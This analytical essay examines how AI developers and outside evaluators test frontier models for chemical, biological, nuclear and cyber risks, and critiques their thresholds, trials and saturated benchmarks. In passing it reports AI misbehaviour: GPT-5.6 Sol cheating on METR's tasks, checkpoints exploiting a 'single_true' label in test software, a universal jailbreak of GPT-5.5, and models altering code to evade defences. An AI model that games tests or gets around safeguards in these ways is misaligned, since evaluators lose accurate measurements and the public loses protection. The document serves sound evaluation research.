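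A threat model can also focus on the wrong obstacle. CB-2 assumes that a shortage of world-leading experts is the "primary barrier" to novel weapons, so a model reaches the threshold only if it can do those experts' work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this treats one bottleneck as the only one. He argues that many smaller barriers add up to a strong defence, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists.

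Suppose an attack has five stages, the attacker must succeed at all of them, and the chances are independent. If the attacker has a 90% chance at each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth, a model that raises the fifth to 50% makes the attack fifty times as likely to succeed. Making the other four certain would multiply the overall chance by only about 1.5. Anthropic's focus on one bottleneck is right in a case like this. But if every stage has a 30% chance and a model raises each to 60%, the attack becomes 32 times as likely to succeed, even though the model has not replaced a rare expert at any stage.

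Nobody outside a weapons programme knows for certain which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic has reduced the damage a mistake would do by having its red-teamers examine the whole process of developing a weapon, and by giving Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. However, a little help at each of many stages would still not count as crossing the threshold.

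### Time, model versions and people

Testers may not have enough time to carry out even a well-designed plan. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved described the testing as less thorough. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automation had made it more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps with repeated attempts at the same task, but much less with a study in which biologists need weeks to work with a model.

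Governments may not get much longer to test models. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Some outside evaluators now have more time and better access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation, and talk to the researchers responsible.

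More access doesn't guarantee a reliable measurement. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning before release, and tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

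Long tests create another problem, because the model keeps changing during testing. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, or intermediate versions, instead of final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Anthropic likewise used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 for most of its exercises with people, and described that version as representative. Such claims are plausible when little training remains, but readers have to trust the company's comparison of the versions.

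The gap is larger when a company tests a different model altogether. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. These tests involve fine-tuning a model on specialised data. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result from such a test for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

Testers are scarce as well. Only three chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to that from a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero out of four. With such a small panel, replacing one person could easily change the overall result.

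The shortage is worse for nuclear weapons and other classified subjects. Many of the experts with the necessary security clearance work for governments, so who sees a model can depend on politics. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar US bodies did. The institute's director wrote that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

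Finally, a company may change its safeguards because of what the testers found, and the changed version then needs a new test, preferably by whoever found the weakness. In six hours of expert red-teaming, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that gets around the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teaming confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Seven months later OpenAI again changed its models' refusals after tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

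### Few routes deeply or many routes lightly

A company with limited time has to choose between testing a few routes in depth and testing many lightly. The case for depth is that serious attackers are persistent and many catastrophic routes involve long projects. A few quick questions won't show whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work. Anthropic therefore bases its chemical and biological assessments on long, multi-step tasks rather than single prompts.

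METR's work at Anthropic shows that investigating one question in depth can produce unexpected findings. METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling due to AI, but the two findings aren't strictly comparable because METR's also covers newer internal models.

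The case for testing broadly is that nobody knows in advance where the weak point is. When outside testers explored GPT-4o's speech mode, they found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which few people would have put on a list of routes to test. Automation also makes it easier to test many routes lightly. OpenAI has used one model to generate harmful goals and trained another to attack ChatGPT, with rewards both for succeeding and for differing from earlier attacks. The second reward is necessary because automated attackers tend either to repeat known tricks or to invent new ones that don't work.

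The better choice depends on how hard the failures are to find and how good the threat model is. Suppose a company has 100 days to test twenty routes, one of which contains a failure. It could spend five days on every route, or 25 days on each of the four that its threat model ranks highest. Five days per route is enough to find a failure that takes three days to find, but not one that takes ten. Spending 25 days per route would find either, but only if the failure is in one of the four routes tested. Four routes picked at random would include it 20% of the time.

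A mixed plan often does better. The company could spend three days on every route and divide the remaining forty days among the top four. It would then find the three-day failure on any route and the ten-day failure on any of those four, but it would miss a failure that takes twenty days to find. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) similarly mixes light and full tests over time. It proposes light tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools. It proposes full assessments before release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for the most capable model on the market.

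The company should also choose one of its four deep routes at random. If testers find a serious failure there, the threat model's ranking of routes may be wrong, which the company could not discover by testing only the top-ranked routes.

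## How fully are biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks tested?

Policies often put biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, but most published tests concern biology. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes eight biological tests and two chemical ones. Like their successors, the 5.1 models, these are one model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on biological and chemical capabilities with ten of the company's own tests, all biological. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported results from seven more.

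| Tests described in the cards' sections on these weapons | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Mythos 5, automated | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5, with people | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI on Astra, automated | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SecureBio on Astra | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are rough. Anthropic's two long virology tasks count as one test, and its internal and external biology red-teams together count as another. OpenAI's ten tests include two that it is retiring. Other ways of counting would change the totals, but the counts of zero would stay the same.

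Anthropic's section headings used to obscure this imbalance. In 2025, the *Claude 4.1 System Card* had a section called "CBRN evaluations" whose subheadings were all about biology. Anthropic still used the term "CBRN" for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It then rewrote its policy around chemical and biological thresholds, and by May its summary for Claude Opus 4.8 named only chemical and biological weapons.

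### Questions about laboratory work

The cheapest test is a set of written questions. Some test knowledge, like the multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They thought many of these knowledge questions resembled a science quiz. A model that answers them correctly can supply hazardous facts, but textbooks also contain such facts.

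Troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed experiment and ask what to change, are more useful. PhD-level virologists wrote a set of these questions, some of which include images, for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In the version OpenAI uses, a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Mythos 5 scored 56%, and Astra scored almost the same.

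Another set, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can fix errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. As Ho and Berg point out, a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI built its own set, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their laboratories and that aren't available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the model still works from an expert's description of the problem, and a beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention.

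Refusals distort the scores too. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions that depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that people rarely write down. Astra got 63% right, well below the expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI then made the cautious choice to count every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, above the baseline. SecureBio leaves refused questions out instead. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, its raw score is 50%, but it scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 62.5% by SecureBio's. Virology scores are therefore hard to compare unless the testers treated refusals the same way.

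### Longer tasks and unpublished data

In a long-form task, the model plans a complex process from start to finish, and testers grade the result against a rubric. Anthropic uses two such tasks about acquiring a pathogen, which it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. On the first, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of an earlier model and just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5 is less capable than the earlier model, and that seems right. But a model could also reach 0.80 by writing longer answers, without knowing any more biology.

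To assess the risk of novel weapons, both companies test whether a model can predict or design biological sequences, using unpublished laboratory data on low-risk topics. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave both companies versions of the same task, in which the model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly.

The companies judge the results by very different standards. Anthropic calls a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, an openly available AI model of proteins. In OpenAI's version, ESM-2 scores 0.288 and the threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, well above ESM-2 but below the threshold. The two versions use different data and scoring, and OpenAI's threshold is supposed to indicate a more dangerous ability. Even so, readers can learn little from a result below the threshold unless they know how the developer chose the threshold.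 OpenAI set the thresholds for its three newest tests largely through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them was difficult.

The tests themselves can be faulty. In one test, which OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one was correct, but some intermediate versions inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". In another test, a second AI model scored the DNA sequences that Astra designed. OpenAI worries that a higher score might only mean that Astra had learned to copy the scoring model's mistakes.

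### Tests with experts and teams

Expert red-teamers can follow up on a vague answer or notice that a confidently stated plan would fail, which a fixed test cannot do. Reviewers of Mythos 5 found that it greatly increased the speed and breadth of expert research. They also found that it proposed complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and that it often carried out requests even after detecting a flaw in them. Such findings are more informative than a percentage score, but they depend on the judgement of a few people.

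Uplift trials are supposed to reduce that dependence. Anthropic's card uses the term for two exercises. In the chemical one, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did better, but one unusually good or bad chemist among the three could have changed the comparison a lot. In the biological one, five teams of three people used the model, and Anthropic mentions no comparison group. Reviewers found critical gaps in every team's plan, which is useful evidence, but the exercise couldn't measure uplift without a comparison group.

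### Tests of the safeguards

Once a developer accepts that its model has a dangerous ability, testing the safeguards matters more than testing the ability again. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with hostile prompts about biology, violence and hacking. An attacking model that was not used in Astra's training wrote half of them. Other automated attackers could adjust their approach over several turns. These tests covered only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations) that attackers also have to get past in the released product.

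Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers. When they detect a request about restricted biology or chemistry in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's section on chemical and biological risk does not describe any attacks on these classifiers, although it lists a bug bounty among the protections. The section on cyber risk does describe attacks on the cyber safeguards, by the UK's AISI, bounty hunters and Anthropic's own staff. Results from similar attacks on the biology and chemistry classifiers would matter more than another virology score, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to help make known weapons.

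### Why Anthropic says yes to CB-1 and no to CB-2

CB-1 is the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to use known weapons. The automated evidence on Mythos 5 was mixed. The model passed the 0.80 mark on one of the two long virology tasks and scored far above the experts on VCT. In a third test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. It produced workable designs for two of ten pathogens, but even Anthropic's lower level of concern required all ten.

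Anthropic says that, given the red-teaming and the strength of earlier models, it would treat Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It doesn't claim that these results prove CB-1 ability. This default is sensible when a catastrophe is possible, but it means the CB-1 tests have little influence, because Anthropic would be unlikely to remove the safeguards over a slightly lower score.

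OpenAI's "High" threshold also concerns novices and known threats. Astra passed the indicative level on three of four tests, and OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion, treating it as High as a precaution.

CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts such weapons require, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

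The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an earlier run of the crop-protection exercise that Anthropic later used for Mythos 5.1. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

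This result is striking, but six teams are too few to rule out a modest advantage for specialists. If generalists and specialists did equally well with the model, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. All six teams had Mythos 5, so the estimate of the time saved is the graders' opinion rather than a measurement against teams working without it.

Two weaknesses supported Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced one that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement. Anthropic also had no way to check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. The company argued that AI models usually do worse in practice than in tests, so it gave good test scores less weight. That may well be true, but critics use the same observation to argue that the tests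 reveal little, while Anthropic uses it to support its finding.

Despite the "below CB-2" rating, the company added the new classifiers to Fable 5 and planned to give only vetted users access to the full biological abilities. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model. It also thought a determined state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

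Later findings rely on this one. In July, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 ability and posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, calls for new CB-2 tests, more exercises with people, and independent risk assessments. To MCNAIR's knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated CB-2 test since May.

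OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-2 is its "Critical" threshold, which covers help for experts with highly dangerous novel threats. Astra stayed below the indicative level on all four current tests, each of which requires predictions about proteins or viruses. None of them tests creative ideation, which OpenAI names as another important bottleneck. If a novel weapon requires the model to make such predictions, a model that fails at them falls short however good its ideas are, but the missing test is a more serious gap if an expert team could make the predictions with other tools.

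### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

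Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

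The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models seriously hindering beginners or more than doubling their success rate.

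Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after the fact, but it is more informative. I would summarise the result as a probable small benefit, or possibly none.

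The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because video shows cell handling better than text does.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Some obstacles were faults in the models that may have since shrunk. Mythos 5, for example, now matches top human candidates on a test of sequence design and prediction. Other obstacles, such as clumsy handling of cells, may remain even as models improve.

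The trial also was not a worst case for 2025. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

By mid-2025, the leading models outscored experts on several biology benchmarks, yet they gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory. Higher scores on written tests in 2026 don't by themselves show that this gap has closed. The sections on biological ability for Mythos 5 and Astra report no comparable laboratory trial with the new models, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its High rating.

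### What written tests leave out

Ho and Berg raised this problem in June 2025, before the trial began. They estimated that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions can't measure hands-on skill. They also barely cover how an attacker would get access to a laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed.

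Many of the other tests were too opaque for outsiders to interpret. In one of Anthropic's uplift trials for Claude Opus 4, the internet group's baseline was 25%, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether a score could exceed 100%. Publishing the range of possible scores would have posed little security risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares such reports with a reporting standard called STREAM.

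Testing a model also can't show how many people with the necessary money and access would want to attack, or whether they would turn to AI. Anthropic's risk assessment depends partly on a judgement about intent. The company says it doesn't currently believe sophisticated states are prioritising attempts to get at Mythos 5's biological abilities. Intelligence agencies are better placed than an AI company to judge what those states are prioritising.

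*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends more precise threat models and realistic experiments with clear controls, and warns against requiring assessments that lack scientific rigour.

Developers reply that written tests are early warnings. Anthropic describes its sequence tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, because a model that can't do these tasks probably can't design a novel pathogen, but one that can might still fail at everything else. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence but argues that written tests are still important. Ho and Berg partly agree. They found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, yet thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out.

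The reply is convincing as long as some models fail the tests. A low score is then reassuring, provided the testers drew out the model's full ability. Once every leading model passes, they all trigger the warning, and it no longer helps distinguish between them. OpenAI believes two of its four High tests may have reached this point.

Laboratory trials take too long to simply replace the cheaper tests. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, rather than for every release. That seems the best compromise, since each trial would also show what a given score on the cheaper tests means in practice.

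### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI says it prioritises biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the test results to set the level for the whole biological and chemical category. The priority is reasonable because an infectious disease, unlike a chemical, can spread from person to person.

Using biology results to estimate chemical risk is harder to defend, because the two fields need different skills. Chemical red-teamers found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors and couldn't reliably write molecular notation, problems that a virology test might not reveal. They still rated its uplift at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the biologists' median rating. At least for that model, biology results would have understated its help with chemistry.

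Using biological tests to stand in for chemical ones does limited harm while OpenAI treats its models as High anyway, because the same level of safeguards then applies to both risks. It would do more harm at the Critical threshold, where all four tests are biological and a negative result means that stricter protections don't apply. A few tests with chemists would be an inexpensive way to check whether the biological tests are a good proxy for chemical risk.

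### Why nuclear tests need a government

Because of the secrecy around nuclear weapons, company staff without security clearance can't write good questions about weapon design or tell whether a model's answers are correct.

Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. The agency assessed the models and gave the company only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic and the agency also developed a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

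A zero in the nuclear column can mean that nobody has published a test, even if someone has run one. Outsiders then can't judge how broad or deep the testing was, and even the company sees only part of it. A government could, for example, publish which version of a model it tested, how long the testers had, and whether they could remove the safeguards, without revealing secrets.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for the lack of radiological tests. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and factories routinely use such material. Radiation safety specialists could probably design useful tests without access to weapon secrets. A better reason for giving these weapons low priority is that they would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. However, cleaning up a contaminated city centre could cost more than $1 billion, the threshold for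 catastrophic damage in California's law, so a developer that skips these tests should explain why.

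## How fully are cyber risks tested?

Testing for cyberattacks has a big advantage over testing for biological weapons, because testers can safely let a model carry out much of an attack. The model can break into a computer set up only for the test, and software can check whether it got in. Governments and companies have built fairly realistic tests this way, but the strongest models now pass many of them.

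### From puzzles to simulated networks

The most common test is a security puzzle called a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a string of text, the "flag", in a small computer system, and the model has to find a weakness that lets it read the flag. AISI, the UK institute, uses 95 narrow tasks of this kind at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These puzzles are easy to run and score, but each one tests a skill in isolation and is built to be solvable, whereas real intruders have to link many steps together without knowing whether a solution exists.

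Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of a flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to build an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. This tests whether a model can use a flaw but not whether it can find one. Testers can also ask a model to search current software for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about yet. Finding one is strong evidence of ability, since the model can't have memorised it. But an exploit is only one part of an attack, because the attacker still has to choose a target, stay hidden and do damage.

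A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry an attack from an early foothold to the end. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the break-in, which in real attacks often begins with deceiving an employee. A joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (2026), lists more differences from real networks. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, and the builders deliberately included a path to the goal. A range also can't show the real consequences of an attack, such as whether a hospital could restore its records before patients came to harm.

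### Google DeepMind's map of an attack

Judging how deeply these tests cover cyberattacks requires a list of what attackers do. The clearest published attempt at one is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). It draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on other incidents, to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing (tricking people with fake messages), malware and zero-day attacks. It gives priority to attacks that are common, do severe damage and could benefit a lot from AI.

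The team then divided the attacks into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and looked for the stages that take attackers the most work. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, 60 of them spent writing malicious code. A model that writes the code could save up to 60 days, while a model that speeds up a two-day stage would save two days at most.

Rodriguez and colleagues studied incident data and surveyed ten Google security experts to find which stages of an attack take the most resources. The experts estimated the resources needed to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

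| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the means of attack | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the attack from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
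| Actions on objectives | Steals, disrupts or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |

These averages rest on few cases. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

Finally, the team selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. That score is out of date, because the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, whereas testers now let much stronger models work for many hours.

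Rodriguez and colleagues' finding about the tests themselves has held up better. They found that cyber evaluations covered exploiting flaws heavily but often left out reconnaissance, evading detection, and persistence, which means keeping access after getting in. Their resource estimates understate the importance of this gap. Evasion and persistence matter mostly during the installation and command-and-control stages, which together took less than 10% of the resources. But an attacker who is detected then can lose everything gained in earlier stages, so days of work are a poor measure of a stage's importance.

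The framework has gaps too. Phishing is one of the seven attack types, but none of the four skill groups in the published results involves deceiving a person. Past incidents are also a weak guide to attacks that only a much stronger model would make possible.

### Results on the 32-step range

AISI's range takes a model through many of these stages in order, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

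In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts. The older checkpoint had finished it three times. With so few attempts, these scores are imprecise. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. A second range, the industrial simulation "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of a real improvement. No model had finished it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

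The improvement came within weeks, without a new model release. So each time OpenAI or Anthropic tests an earlier version of a model and calls it representative, the company needs evidence that this is true for cyber abilities.

According to CAISI, four publicly released closed models had finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" by July, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that others could run it themselves. By late October, AISI had announced no newer result on the range.

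### Why a passed test sets no upper limit

A range without defenders is easier to attack than a well-protected company network. This easier test was useful while models kept failing it, because a model that can't take over an undefended network probably can't take over a defended one either. In 2024 AISI published a template for developers who want to make this kind of "inability" argument to show that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities.

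The lack of defenders makes a model's failure on the range more reassuring, but that argument no longer works once a model finishes the range. The lack of defenders then becomes the range's main weakness, because finishing shows that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network but not whether it could attack a strongly defended one.

Basic puzzles are also too easy to measure the full ability of frontier models. Every current frontier model has fully solved them since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A perfect score shows only that a model has at least the ability the hardest task requires, so two models with full marks could still differ widely in ability. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

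AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completes all six every time.

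It does so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the estimate. On the ranges, models get 100 million tokens, and their results are still improving when they reach that limit.

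New tests quickly become too easy for the best models. In July, CAISI found that the most capable models built exploits giving them full control in an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, although OpenAI counted the best of five attempts at each task. OpenAI also tested Astra on a new benchmark, SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts, and this was the first time the benchmark had appeared in one of the company's system cards.

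The next step is to add defenders, and AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, already includes some defences on the target computers. Models sometimes altered their code to get past these defences, but they also missed hidden ways in, varied a lot between runs, and left signs that defenders could notice. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already observed in March that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

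Both observations predate Astra, but later results also suggest that evasion is a weak point. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports that Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in tests of finding and exploiting flaws. In evasion it succeeded only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is thus one of the few skills for which a test still shows a limit, and Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that evaluators were neglecting it.

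### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity, without human help, in many real-world critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra protections against attack. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

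On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model met the Critical threshold. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Some of OpenAI's existing tests were of little use for this decision. It had used internal capture-the-flag puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench for the lower High threshold, but retired both because models had saturated them. It also doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

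OpenAI gives no formula for combining its results, but the experiments that its own experts supervised seem to have determined the decision, because they match the first condition most closely. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used software, and common research tools. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work in parallel). The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas.

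Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

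OpenAI's successes still count despite Irregular's failures, since one working exploit is enough to prove that a model can build one. The test conditions also differed. For example, Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. However, OpenAI had to extrapolate from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. It also gave no numerical threshold for the cyber tests, unlike for the biological ones.

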